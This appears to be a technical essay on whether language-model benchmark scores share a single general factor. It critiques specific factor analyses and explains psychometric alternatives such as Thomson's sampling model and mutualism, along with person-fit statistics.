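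The formula for a correlation after adjustment gives a consistent answer. A first component of 90% on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.875. If date explains 60% of both tests, the adjusted correlation is

(0.875 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.69,

close to the 0.71 that Krakauer found. Improvement over time is thus the larger part of the factor in his sample, but models that are good for their date on one benchmark still tend to be good for their date on the others.

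### Progress within the trend

Adjusting for release date can remove too much. Zhu points out that later models have newer data, better algorithms and more refined post-training (the stages after initial training on text), so the trend partly reflects real progress.

In the two-cohort example, the late models might be better at both code and history because their developers improved general reasoning. Subtracting the cohort means would then remove evidence of a shared ability. Scores alone cannot show whether this happened or whether code and history improved separately. A training experiment could test this by changing one part of the training and checking which scores change.

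The unadjusted factor describes how far a model has advanced along the industry's overall trend, while the adjusted factor describes whether models that are ahead of their contemporaries on one benchmark are also ahead on others. The comparison with contemporaries is usually more informative for judging a specialist. A code model from 2026 might beat a generalist from 2023 on a history test simply because it is three years newer, which would not make it broad by 2026 standards.

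### Predicting a benchmark left out of the analysis

Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a model's score on an unseen benchmark better than a single overall score does. This test does not depend on counting factors. Zhu set aside one of the four work-like benchmarks and split the 96 configurations into five groups. A prediction method learned from four of the groups how scores on the other eleven benchmarks relate to scores on the one set aside, and Zhu checked its predictions on the fifth group. Zhu repeated this for all five groups and all four benchmarks, re-estimating the factors each time from the four training groups alone so that the test group could not influence them.

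Ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small to limit overfitting, explained 77% of the variance in the missing benchmark when it used the plain average of the eleven scores, and 81% when it used three factors. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1. The best method that used only release timing and scale explained 46% of the variance.

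A second linear method, the elastic net, gave nearly the same improvement. But the three factors increased the squared error of two tree-based methods, random forests and gradient boosting, by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. These methods make predictions by repeatedly splitting the models at score thresholds. They usually need more than the 77 or so training cases available here, and the extra inputs probably gave them more chances to fit noise. They also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when given only the average. This makes the linear result more credible, but the advantage of using several factors depends on the method.

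Under ridge regression, three factors also predicted seven of the eight benchmarks that are not work-like better than the average did, so the improvement is not specific to work-like benchmarks. The test also cannot show that paid work requires a separate ability, because the remaining work-like benchmarks were still among the predictors.

Parallel analysis had found no sign of this extra structure, because the second eigenvalue (0.91) was below the threshold (1.57). A factor that small can still carry information about individual models. But the overall average accounts for most of the predictive accuracy, and knowing more about a model's profile adds about four percentage points.

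### The claimed decline of the general factor

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* divides the models into four periods and repeats the principal component analysis in each, using four benchmarks (the core battery without GPQA Diamond). The first component's share of the variance peaks at 92%, then falls to 64% in the period when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last column of the table gives a rough calculation of the average share the first component would have in a table of the same size filled with random, normally distributed scores.

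| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | about 72% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | about 46% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | about 48% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | about 60% |

The last period has only four models. Subtracting each benchmark's mean makes their four rows add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth, and three components of the correlation matrix must account for all the variance. The first must account for at least a third of it, and would usually account for around 60% by chance even if the benchmarks were unrelated. The 64% that Krakauer found is barely higher. With four models, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98.

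Krakauer also cites a second eigenvalue of 1.88 in this period as a possible sign of a new factor. This number cannot be right, because the eigenvalues for four benchmarks add up to 4 and the first is 64% of that, or 2.56, which leaves only 1.44 for the other three combined. Apparently one step of the calculation divided by N and another by N − 1. Correcting for this gives 1.41, again about what random scores produce. Krakauer describes conclusions from such small samples as provisional and notes in his appendix that parallel analysis is impossible for the last period.

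The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, compares eight models with seven. Krakauer attributes it to specialisation. He argues that the time trend cannot be responsible because each period is short, although the first of these two lasts thirteen months. But the fall could also have happened because the later models were closer together in overall strength. If the general factor's variance shrank to 30% of its earlier value and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.90 would become 0.73, which matches the change in the table. This is plausible because average scores on the five core benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and scores have less room to differ as they approach 100%. The decline may be real, but these data don't establish that specialisation caused it.

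Krakauer gives even more importance to what he calls the Great Rotation. He added the models one at a time in order of release and measured how far the first component's direction (its set of benchmark weights) turned at each step. Adding DeepSeek V3, released in late 2024, to the five-benchmark table turned the direction by 6.4 degrees, while most other additions turned it by 1 to 3 degrees. Krakauer suggests that the meaning of general ability changed once models began to leave procedural work to tools such as code interpreters.

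A turn of 6.4 degrees leaves the weights almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.994 between the old and new sets. The turn also comes from a single model. When Krakauer removed DeepSeek V3 from the complete sample, the direction turned by 5.6 degrees, more than for any other model. In the four-benchmark table, no step turned the direction by more than 0.57 degrees. A further difficulty for the tool explanation is that, as Krakauer notes, these benchmarks were designed for models working without tools.

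His residual analysis is more relevant to specialists. After removing the first component, he found that seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of trade-offs, in which models gain in code, for example, at the expense of knowledge. However, removing a component forces negative correlations to appear. When all K benchmarks have equal weights on the first component, as they nearly do here, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero. If one is positive, the others must be negative on balance. With equal leftover variances, the mean correlation is then exactly

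−1 / (K − 1) = −1/4 = −0.25.

The observed mean is almost the same, so it is not evidence of a trade-off. The leftover correlation is +0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and +0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval. These two pairs also have the highest correlations in the date-adjusted data, at 0.86 and 0.90. This suggests two narrower groupings beneath the general factor, one for hard reasoning and one for step-by-step execution, though they are tentative with only nineteen models. All ten date-adjusted correlations are positive, so models that did better than expected for their release date in one area generally did not do worse than expected in another.

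### Copies of the same base model

Developers often fine-tune an existing base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Models built on one popular base can therefore make up much of a sample. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists 90 models built on Qwen3-4B-Base and 39 built on SmolLM3-3B-Base among those it newly evaluated. The smaller sample of 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed has the same problem, since it includes several variants of GPT-3 and of InstructGPT, which was fine-tuned from GPT-3.

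Related models contribute similar products to a correlation. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a family of *m* models is worth:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the products of two models in the same family. If ρ were 0.8, the 90 Qwen models would be worth about 1.2 independent models and the 39 SmolLM models also about 1.2. An analyst who treated them as 129 cases would report confidence intervals that were far too narrow. Parallel analysis would also keep too many factors, because it would set its threshold from random tables with 129 independent rows.

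Copies can also distort the correlation in either direction. If fine-tuning changed almost nothing, these 129 models would plot as roughly two points, one for each base model, and two points always lie on a straight line. The correlation would be close to +1 if one base model were better on both tests, and close to −1 if each were better on one. Real samples contain more than two families, but the largest families still have the most influence. Kearns excluded models only when their results were incomplete, so his 4,395 rows contain much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

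It is better to keep all the models in a family and calculate uncertainty by family, for example by resampling whole families at a time, than to keep only one model from each. A fine-tuned model is not always a near-copy of its base model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version as separate families because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. Many code and mathematics models are fine-tuned versions of a general base model, and keeping only the version with the highest overall score would tend to discard these specialists.

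### Frontier models and generalists

Some analyses include only frontier models, the most capable of their time. This weakens the general factor by narrowing the range of model strength, and it can even reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 across all models and their scores are normally distributed. Among the top tenth of models by total score, the correlation is only about 0.21. If the correlation across all models is 0.5, it falls to about −0.33 in the top tenth. A model with a mediocre result on one benchmark can get into the top tenth only with an excellent result on the other, so the selection creates an apparent trade-off that does not exist among models in general.

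Zhu describes the Artificial Analysis sample as a convenience sample of frontier systems, because it depends on which models vendors chose to submit. Yet the mean rank correlation across the 96 complete configurations is 0.79, so this selection has not removed the general factor in the sample. The gap between the leaderboard's older and newer groups suggests that it still covers a wide range of ability.

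Including only generalists has the opposite effect. Suppose code and history scores correlate at 0.8 among generalists, and one model in ten is a code specialist. The specialists average 2 standard deviations higher than the generalists in code and 1 lower in history, but their scores have the same spread and correlation as the generalists' scores. Across all the models, the correlation is about 0.51. An analyst who left out the specialists would therefore find a much stronger general factor, and might conclude that models with strong code ability nearly always have strong historical knowledge too.

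Researchers who require complete data can exclude specialists unintentionally. Zhu admitted a configuration only if it had scores on at least eight of thirteen benchmarks, and the main analysis required scores on all twelve in the final set. Krakauer's core analysis uses 19 of his 39 models because it also requires complete data. Nobody is likely to run a protein model or a chess engine on a battery of language benchmarks, so these systems are excluded. The resulting factor describes systems that developers considered worth testing on every benchmark, and its loadings need not hold for a specialist.

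## Mathematical models that produce one factor without one ability

Quite different mechanisms can produce the same correlations between tests. Since Spearman's time, psychologists trying to explain differences between people have built several models that produce a single factor without including a general ability. The mathematics applies equally well to language models, but whether the mechanisms also apply is mostly conjecture.

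### Sampling from many small elements

Spearman believed that only a general factor could produce a table of correlations like the one from his preparatory school. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced such a table with dice. He treated a test score as the total of a set of dice, so two tests that count some of the same dice have correlated totals. With n₁ dice in one test, n₂ in the other and s in both, the correlation is

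s / √(n₁n₂).

Thomson designed ten imaginary tests that depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each. No die counted towards all ten, so there was no general factor. Two of the tests, for example, had 20 and 21 dice with 5 in common, which gives a correlation of 5/√(20 × 21) ≈ 0.24. He then calculated the correlations for a second set of ten tests that did have a general factor, because 19 dice counted towards every test. The correlations in the two sets differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand people to tell the sets apart.

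Thomson and his students also threw the 145 dice 36 times, as if testing a class of 36 boys, and the results passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Thomson had shown only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping narrower ones, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability was a fiction.

He had chosen the overlaps by hand, and Spearman objected to the arrangement. A later version of the model leaves them to chance. Suppose that the mind contains N independent elements, which Thomson called bonds, and that test *i* uses each element with probability pᵢ. It will use about pᵢN elements, and will share about pᵢpⱼN of them with test *j*. If all the elements vary equally between people, the dice formula gives an expected correlation of

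rᵢⱼ = pᵢpⱼN / √(pᵢN × pⱼN) = √(pᵢpⱼ).

Suppose two tests draw on a pool of 1,000 elements, with p = 0.64 and p = 0.81. They use about 640 and 810 elements and share about 518, so their correlation is 518/√(640 × 810) = 0.72. A one-factor model with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 gives the same correlation, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two models agree for any number of tests because √(pᵢpⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ. Each test therefore correlates with the others as if its loading were the square root of the fraction of elements it uses.

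In the sampling model, the sum of all N elements behaves like *g*, because test *i* correlates with it at √pᵢ, which is exactly the test's loading. But the sum is only a total, so two people can have the same sum while being strong in different elements. The model closely matches a single factor only when there are many elements. With 1,000, the correlation in the example would usually fall within about 0.01 of 0.72. With 20, chance differences in overlap would typically move it by about 0.06. Some tests would then share more elements than their loadings predict, which an analyst could mistake for a narrower ability.

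Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived the model and argued that existing data could not distinguish it from Spearman's. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, reached the same statistical conclusion but stressed that the two models imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck had other objections to the sampling model. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on the general factor, although a narrow test should presumably use few elements. Similar tests, such as remembering digits forwards and backwards, can correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate highly. Brain damage can also destroy one specific skill, but losing elements that many tests use should cause general impairment. These objections are reasonable, but they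 depend on guesses about which tests use which elements, and a test that looks narrow may use a large part of the brain.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes a more basic objection. If every element can contribute to every test, then each element is already a small piece of general ability, and the model merely restates Spearman's idea from a different starting point. He is right that the random version assumes a common pool that all tests draw on, although the 1916 version did not, since no die contributed to more than half the tests. But the model differs substantively from Spearman's idea because the elements in the pool are independent. Improving one leaves the others unchanged, so a person can gain a great deal on one test and nothing on another.

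*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a set of notes by a statistician, suggests a way to check for a single factor that uses more than correlations. Under a one-factor model, people's expected scores on several tests must lie on a straight line, because a single number determines them all. Under Thomson's model, with thousands of elements, they can lie anywhere. Measuring the same people repeatedly might therefore show whether their distances from the line are stable. But Spearman's model also gave each test a specific part, which can be just as stable, so stable distances would count only against a version in which everything outside the general factor is noise.

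### Several general processes

In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) propose a newer relative of the sampling model to explain the positive manifold. As Burgoyne et al. (2022) summarize the theory, all cognitive tests draw on one pool of general processes, so they all correlate. Tests with similar content also share specific processes, so verbal tests cluster together, as do spatial tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) identifies the general processes with executive attention, the control of what a person attends to. There are several such processes, so the general factor does not correspond to any one of them.

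Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities. It is similar to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from a person's education, job, neighbourhood and salary. Such an index can be useful for prediction without causing anything it summarises. An overall benchmark score for language models could also be an index of this kind, and a leaderboard would look the same whether or not it was.

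### Mutualism

Abilities might also correlate because each one helps the others grow. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares the mind to a lake. A survey of many lakes might find that those with good water also have more kinds of plants and animals, and factor analysis of the measurements would yield a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists could explain this by how the parts of the ecosystem affect one another, without looking for a single quality that good lakes have more of.

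The growth equation comes from models of animal populations. For ability *i*,

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ,

where the sum covers all the other abilities. Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ its growth rate, and Kᵢ the limit it would reach on its own. The first term describes ordinary growth that slows down near the limit. In the second, Mᵢⱼ is the strength with which ability *j* supports ability *i*. People differ in their limits K, but the influences M are the same for everyone.

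Growth stops when dxᵢ/dt is zero. Dividing the right-hand side by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ then gives

Kᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ = 0, or in matrix form, x = K + Mx.

Moving Mx to the left gives (I − M)x = K, and so

x = (I − M)⁻¹K.

Each ability ends up as a weighted sum of all the limits, provided the influences are weak enough for growth to stop. The growth rates and starting levels do not appear in this sum.

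With two abilities and a mutual influence of 0.5, the solution is

x₁ = (4/3)K₁ + (2/3)K₂ and x₂ = (2/3)K₁ + (4/3)K₂.

Suppose K₁ and K₂ are independent and each has a variance of 1. Then each ability has a variance of 16/9 + 4/9 = 20/9, and their covariance is 8/9 + 8/9 = 16/9. The abilities therefore have a correlation of 16/20 = 0.8, even though the two limits are independent.

When there are many abilities, much weaker influences are enough. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities and set every influence to 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted well. They compared this with a simulation without mutual influence in which the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if one underlying resource determined them all. The results looked nearly the same. When all the influences are equal, the mutualism model and a one-factor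 model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations.

Mutualism can also produce narrower factors. When van der Maas and colleagues divided the abilities into four groups, with influences of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups, they recovered four correlated factors with a general one above them. In *A complex network framework to model cognition*, Rosell-Tarragó, Cozzo and Díaz-Guilera (2018) gave everyone the same limit on each ability and varied only the links between abilities from person to person. The model produced one factor when the links were placed at random and four when they were concentrated within four clusters. So the number of factors can depend on how abilities are connected, even if everyone has the same limits.

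Some influences can be negative without eliminating the positive manifold. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that time spent becoming an expert at chess can't be spent on other pursuits. They still found mostly positive correlations when nearly a fifth of the influences were negative. A positive manifold across a population therefore doesn't rule out a trade-off between two particular skills.

### Possible counterparts in language models

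In a language model, the sampling model's elements might be facts, procedures or circuits (groups of network components that together carry out a computation). A circuit that tracks which object a sentence refers to could help with both a history question and a piece of code. Krakauer connects the dispute between Spearman and Thomson to language models in roughly this way. He treats the transformer architecture and the training objective as candidates for a shared mechanism, and overlapping training text as a source of correlation that would not need one.

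For scores on different benchmarks to correlate, the models must differ in how much they learned, and the benchmarks' questions must depend on some of the same material. Overlapping text cannot fully explain the correlation, because models that had all learned the same things would not differ in score.

The assumption that the elements are independent is also implausible for language models. Suppose that a benchmark depends on 6,400 elements, that a model has each one with a probability of one half, and that its score is the share it has. The standard deviation of scores across models would be only 0.6 percentage points. Real differences are far larger. For example, average scores rose by 21 points between two of Krakauer's periods. Either the elements are few and large, or something such as more training adds many of them at once. In the second case, the amount of training is a common cause,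 but it need not correspond to a single ability inside the model.

The counterpart of mutualism in AI models is transfer during training, in which learning one skill makes another easier to learn. Practice with code might help a model follow long chains of conditions, which might help with mathematics. The limits K could correspond to how much good data the developer has for each skill. Transfer can also be a negative influence, because training on one domain can overwrite what a network has learned about another. This is only an analogy so far. Van der Maas and colleagues wrote their equation for the development of human abilities, and it does not cover the change in limits that occurs when a developer changes the data mixture halfway through training.

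A third possibility has no counterpart in human psychology. Developers may simply pay for many unrelated skills at once. If bᵢ is the total effort behind model *i*, in money, data and computing power, its skill on benchmark *j* might be

zᵢⱼ = λⱼbᵢ + εᵢⱼ.

This model is the one-factor equation with effort in place of ability. If effort accounts for 80% of the variance in each skill, all the skills correlate at 0.8, even if work on one skill never improves another. The factor is a real common cause, but it measures the developers' budgets.

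### Epoch AI's deep and contingent accounts

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3, addresses the same question about language models. It contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising that ability. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes completely unrelated work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of that work.

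Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023, using models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Among the benchmarks with the most weight, they ranged from 0.30 for a graduate-level science benchmark to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline significant and the rest looked like noise.

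The second component gives positive weights to four agentic benchmarks, in which a model has to act over many steps, for example by operating a desktop computer. It gives negative weights to two vision tests and to the hardest FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

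Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent account. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without a separate investment. A real second dimension contradicts the deep account as Epoch AI defines it, because developers can then do something other than raise the one ability. But it is consistent with a milder version in which models have a strong general ability and some narrower skills, as in a bifactor model.

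When all the weights in the first component are positive, the second must have weights of both signs. Its negative weight on mathematics therefore describes results relative to a model's overall level, and cannot establish that Claude models were bad at mathematics. The five Claude models are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than five independent models would. Epoch AI filled in missing scores by averaging the five models with the most similar results. This could have made both components look stronger by making models with missing scores appear more like the models used to fill them in.

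Epoch AI considers developers' spending better evidence than the component. Developers invest heavily in specialised data, such as training environments for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if general training improved everything by itself. But they might buy this data for its direct benefits even if training on it also transferred widely.

### The case for a single ability

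The best argument for a single ability is that language models have often improved at tasks that nobody was specifically training them to do. Epoch AI recalls that, as large language models gained ground, those trained to predict the next word on relatively uncurated web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. This would be hard to explain if developers had to train every skill separately. A defender of the contingent account could reply that web text contains examples of almost everything, so developers had trained many skills with little effort and without listing them. That reply is less convincing the further a task is from anything in the text.

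A language model also has a more obvious candidate for a shared mechanism than a brain does, since one network answers all the questions. The architecture cannot explain why some models score higher than others, because it is almost the same in every model. The ability would have to be something that varies between models, such as how well a network has learned to combine the information in its prompt. This is a guess, but researchers could check it by examining networks.

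Tredoux also argues that a larger supply of independent elements is not enough to solve a complex task, because the steps depend on one another. Something has to divide the task up, put the steps in order and combine the results, and he regards this orchestration as part of general intelligence. The argument is somewhat persuasive for long agentic tasks, but less so for the multiple-choice tests behind much of the evidence on language models, where many questions need only one fact.

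Some evidence that seems to favour a single ability fits the alternatives equally well. Krakauer cites the finding that general factors from independently constructed human test batteries correlate above 0.95. The sampling model predicts nearly the same result. If each test uses half of the elements, the totals of two separate batteries of twenty tests will correlate at about 0.95, because each battery covers nearly all the elements. Correlations that survive adjustment for model size and release date count against size and date as explanations, but not against transfer or shared elements. Developers can also differ in effort even among models of the same size and date.

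### Observations that could separate the accounts

Because the accounts predict the same correlations across finished models, researchers need other evidence to distinguish between them. Researchers can intervene on language models in ways they cannot with people, and can save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, at any point in training.

| Account | After training on one skill | Across many training runs | On an unusual test with no leaked answers |
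|---|---|---|---|
| Single ability | If the ability rises, all tests improve in proportion to their loadings | Skills correlate from early on | Scores follow the general factor |
| Sampling | Tests improve according to the elements they share with the trained skill | Skills correlate from early on | Scores follow the factor if the test uses common elements |
| Mutualism | Linked skills improve, some sooner and more than others | Correlations start low and grow | Scores follow the factor if other skills support this one |
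| Separate investment | Only the trained skill improves | Skills correlate only if the investments do | Little or no relation |

The training experiment is the most direct test, but a negative result is ambiguous. If practice on code improves only the code benchmark, the skills may be unrelated, or the model may have learned the benchmark's format without gaining any ability. Improvement on distant tests would be more informative because it would count against separate investment, and its pattern would help to narrow down the remaining accounts. The single-ability account predicts the same relative improvements whichever skill the researchers train, while mutualism and sampling predict that training on code and training on history will help different tests.

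Researchers could run a cleaner version of this experiment by training many small models and choosing the amount of data for each skill independently and at random. A model with a lot of code data would then be no more likely than others to have a lot of history data. The general factor should disappear in these models if separate investment caused it. If it remained, some learning must be crossing from one skill to another. However, small models may transfer less, or differently, than the large ones that people want to know about.

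Comparing checkpoints could identify mutualism in particular, because in the simulations abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they develop. A researcher would need many separate training runs and would correlate skills across runs at the same stage. Within one run, nearly every skill improves with time, so skills would correlate highly across checkpoints even without mutualism. The tests would also have to be easy enough to detect early progress, because early checkpoints tend to score close to guessing on hard tests, and mostly random scores correlate weakly under any account. Mutualism would also be more likely if the level of one skill at a checkpoint predicted how fast another grew afterwards.

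Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. Developers could not have targeted the skill in advance, so a strong correlation would be good evidence against the contingent account. However, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get attention when the top models do badly on them, which would bias the set of unusual tests that people hear about. The finding that the picture puzzles hardly correlated with ordinary benchmarks is the kind of evidence this test would produce, but it comes from a very small sample.

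Krakauer tried to settle a similar question with existing scores. He reasoned that the groupings left after removing the first component would reflect something real in how the models compute if they stayed the same from one period to the next. In his four-benchmark battery, four of the six leftover correlations kept their sign between the second and third periods, and he took this as partial support. But all four were negative, and removing a component usually makes the leftover correlations negative. Even perfectly stable groupings would not identify the source of the general factor, because mutualism produces them as easily as a hierarchy of abilities does.

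### What follows for a specialist

The accounts' predictions differ most for a model whose developer has raised one skill. Suppose that code and history scores correlate at 0.8 across existing models, and a developer trains an average model on code until its code score is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. For an ordinary model with this code score, the correlation predicts a history score 0.8 × 2.7 ≈ 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, whichever account is true. For the specialist, the predicted history score depends on what the training changed.

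| Account | What the code training raises | Resulting history score |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability | The general ability itself | +2.7 |
| Sampling | All the elements behind the code test, equally | +2.1 |
| Mutualism | The limit on code, with a mutual influence of 0.5 | +1.3 |
| Separate investment | Code alone | 0 |

In the mutualism row, the training raises K₁ by 3. According to the equations for two abilities, code then rises by 4 and history by 2. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(20/9) ≈ 1.49, gives gains of 2.7 and 1.3 standard deviations. Both skills improve, but history improves much less than one would expect from the correlation.

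The single-ability account also allows a score of 0 if the training improves only what is specific to the code test, and the sampling account does if the training improves only elements that history questions never use. Under mutualism, the history score might stay near average if the training stopped before the benefit spread, or fall if code training interfered with history. Every account therefore allows a narrow specialist, and all but separate investment allow a broad one. Under separate investment, breadth would have to come from the model's earlier training or from work on the other skills.

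## What a factor score says about a single system

Suppose that four tests, in code, history, law and biology, each have a loading of 0.9 on one general factor. Any two of them then correlate at 0.81, and the remaining 0.19 of each test's variance comes from specific skill and error. A code specialist takes the tests and scores three standard deviations above the mean in code and one below it in each of the other three. An average generalist scores at the mean in all four.

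To estimate a system's factor position, the analyst looks for the value of η that brings the predicted scores, 0.9η, as close as possible to the observed ones. With equal loadings, minimising the squared differences gives

η̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) / (4 × 0.9).

The specialist's scores add up to 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the generalist's also add up to 0, so both have a factor score of 0. Some scoring methods pull estimates towards the mean, but with equal loadings they all depend on the same sum. Unequal loadings would change the numbers, but any weighted sum would still give the same value to many different profiles.

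### Between systems and within one

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that a factor model describes differences between the people tested, not how any of them produces an answer. If so, the model cannot show that the two systems contain the same amount of general ability. In the paper's example, Einstein completes the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence, which is needed only to explain why Einstein solves more of these problems than someone else.

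Borsboom and colleagues argue formally that a cause must vary with its effect. In the standard factor model, a person's position on the factor is a constant, so that person's answers cannot vary with it. One could reply that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent, but they think this is a disguised comparison between Einstein and another person. Such comparisons are harmless for height, since Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man, but nobody has shown that intelligence works the same way.

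Percentages of variance are also easy to misapply to a single system. If genes accounted for 90% of the variation in height, that would not make any one person's height 90% genetic. In the four-test example, the general factor accounts for 81% of the variance in code scores but none of the specialist's lead in code. The specialist's factor score is 0, so its predicted code score is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and its entire lead of three standard deviations is in the residual.

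In 2004, the psychologist Peter Molenaar set out when patterns across people can also describe individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) explain in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* that the process must be ergodic, which requires that each person's scores have no trend over time and that the same model generates everyone's scores. Molenaar and Campbell write in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that processes rarely meet such conditions. Language models probably don't meet them either, because a model's scores trend over training, and developers use different data and methods, so their systems need not have the same internal structure.

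Borsboom and colleagues describe a simulation by Molenaar and colleagues in which each person had their own factor model, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone at a single time point, a model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, even though most of the people had a different structure. A strong general factor could therefore appear across hundreds of language models even if their abilities were organised very differently.

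The relationship can even reverse. Borsboom and Haslbeck give the example of typing. Fast typists usually make fewer errors than slow ones, because they are better typists, but forcing someone to type faster leads to more errors. Something similar could happen with training budgets. Suppose that a system's code skill is b + d and its history skill is b − d, where b is the developer's total effort and d is how far that effort favours code. If b and d are independent, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 across developers, the two skills correlate at

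(4 − 0.25) / (4 + 0.25) ≈ 0.88.

But if one developer keeps b fixed and changes only d, the skills of the resulting versions correlate at −1.

Weinberger argued in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals. *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom's 2017 reply, credits this argument with showing how strong the assumptions of latent variable models are. If Weinberger is right, anyone who says that a general factor causes the differences between language models is also making a claim about what happens inside each model, and correlations across models cannot establish that claim.

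Psychologists can't test the assumption that equally intelligent people have the same chance of answering a question correctly, but researchers can partly test the equivalent assumption in language models. Suppose 70% of people at John's level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% of them might always get it right and the rest never do. To find out which, a psychologist would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory after each attempt. A researcher can do this with a language model by starting a new session each time. This would show how much the model's answers vary by chance, but not how its skills are organised.

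Population data can still help researchers understand individuals. Borsboom and Haslbeck note that the evidence linking smoking to cancer as a cause comes largely from comparisons between people. They propose using such patterns to narrow down the possible theories. A theory of how language models acquire skills should predict that benchmark scores correlate across models, and researchers can reject one that does not. This uses the factor much less directly than inferring a property of one system from its score.

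### Person fit

The residuals contain the information that the factor score leaves out. Both systems have predicted scores of 0 on every test. To measure how far a system departs from its predictions, the analyst squares each residual, divides it by the residual variance and adds up the results. For the specialist this gives

misfit = Σ(zⱼ − 0.9η̂)² / 0.19 = (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 0.19 = 12 / 0.19 ≈ 63.

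If systems follow the one-factor model and their residuals are normally distributed, misfit has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That is one fewer than the number of tests because the analyst estimated η from the same scores. Misfit then averages 3, and it exceeds 7.8 in 5% of systems and 16.3 in 0.1%. A value of 63 or more would occur in about one in eight trillion systems.

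The generalist's misfit is 0, so its profile is flatter than is typical under the model. A more typical profile with the same factor score would be (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4), with a misfit of 2.8. Some unevenness is normal, so a system can count as a generalist without doing equally well on every test.

Psychologists call measures of this kind person-fit statistics, and use them to find people whose answers do not match the pattern that their overall score predicts. A poor fit might come from copying, guessing, or misunderstanding the instructions. Similarly, the specialist's poor fit shows that one number describes it badly, but does not identify the cause, which could be its training in code, leaked code questions in its training data, or a formatting problem that lowered its other three scores.

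Person fit can also detect unevenness within a single test. For example, a system's estimated position might give it a 90% chance on each of three easy questions and a 10% chance on each of three hard ones. If it gets the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, that pattern has a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The reverse pattern has the same total of three correct answers but a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A common statistic takes the logarithm of this probability, subtracts its expected value and divides by its standard deviation. It is 0.8 for the first pattern and −7.3 for the second. A model that solves difficult problems of one kind and fails simple ones of another could therefore have an ordinary total but a very poor fit.

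### Why misfit is not a measure of narrowness

A system that scores equally far below average on all four tests fits the one-factor model perfectly. If its scores are (−2, −2, −2, −2), its factor score is −2.2 and its misfit is 0. Such a system might be a weak generalist that can do simple tasks in all four subjects, or a program that answers at random. A chess engine that scored zero on every test would also have a nearly flat profile if those zeros were about equally far below the averages.

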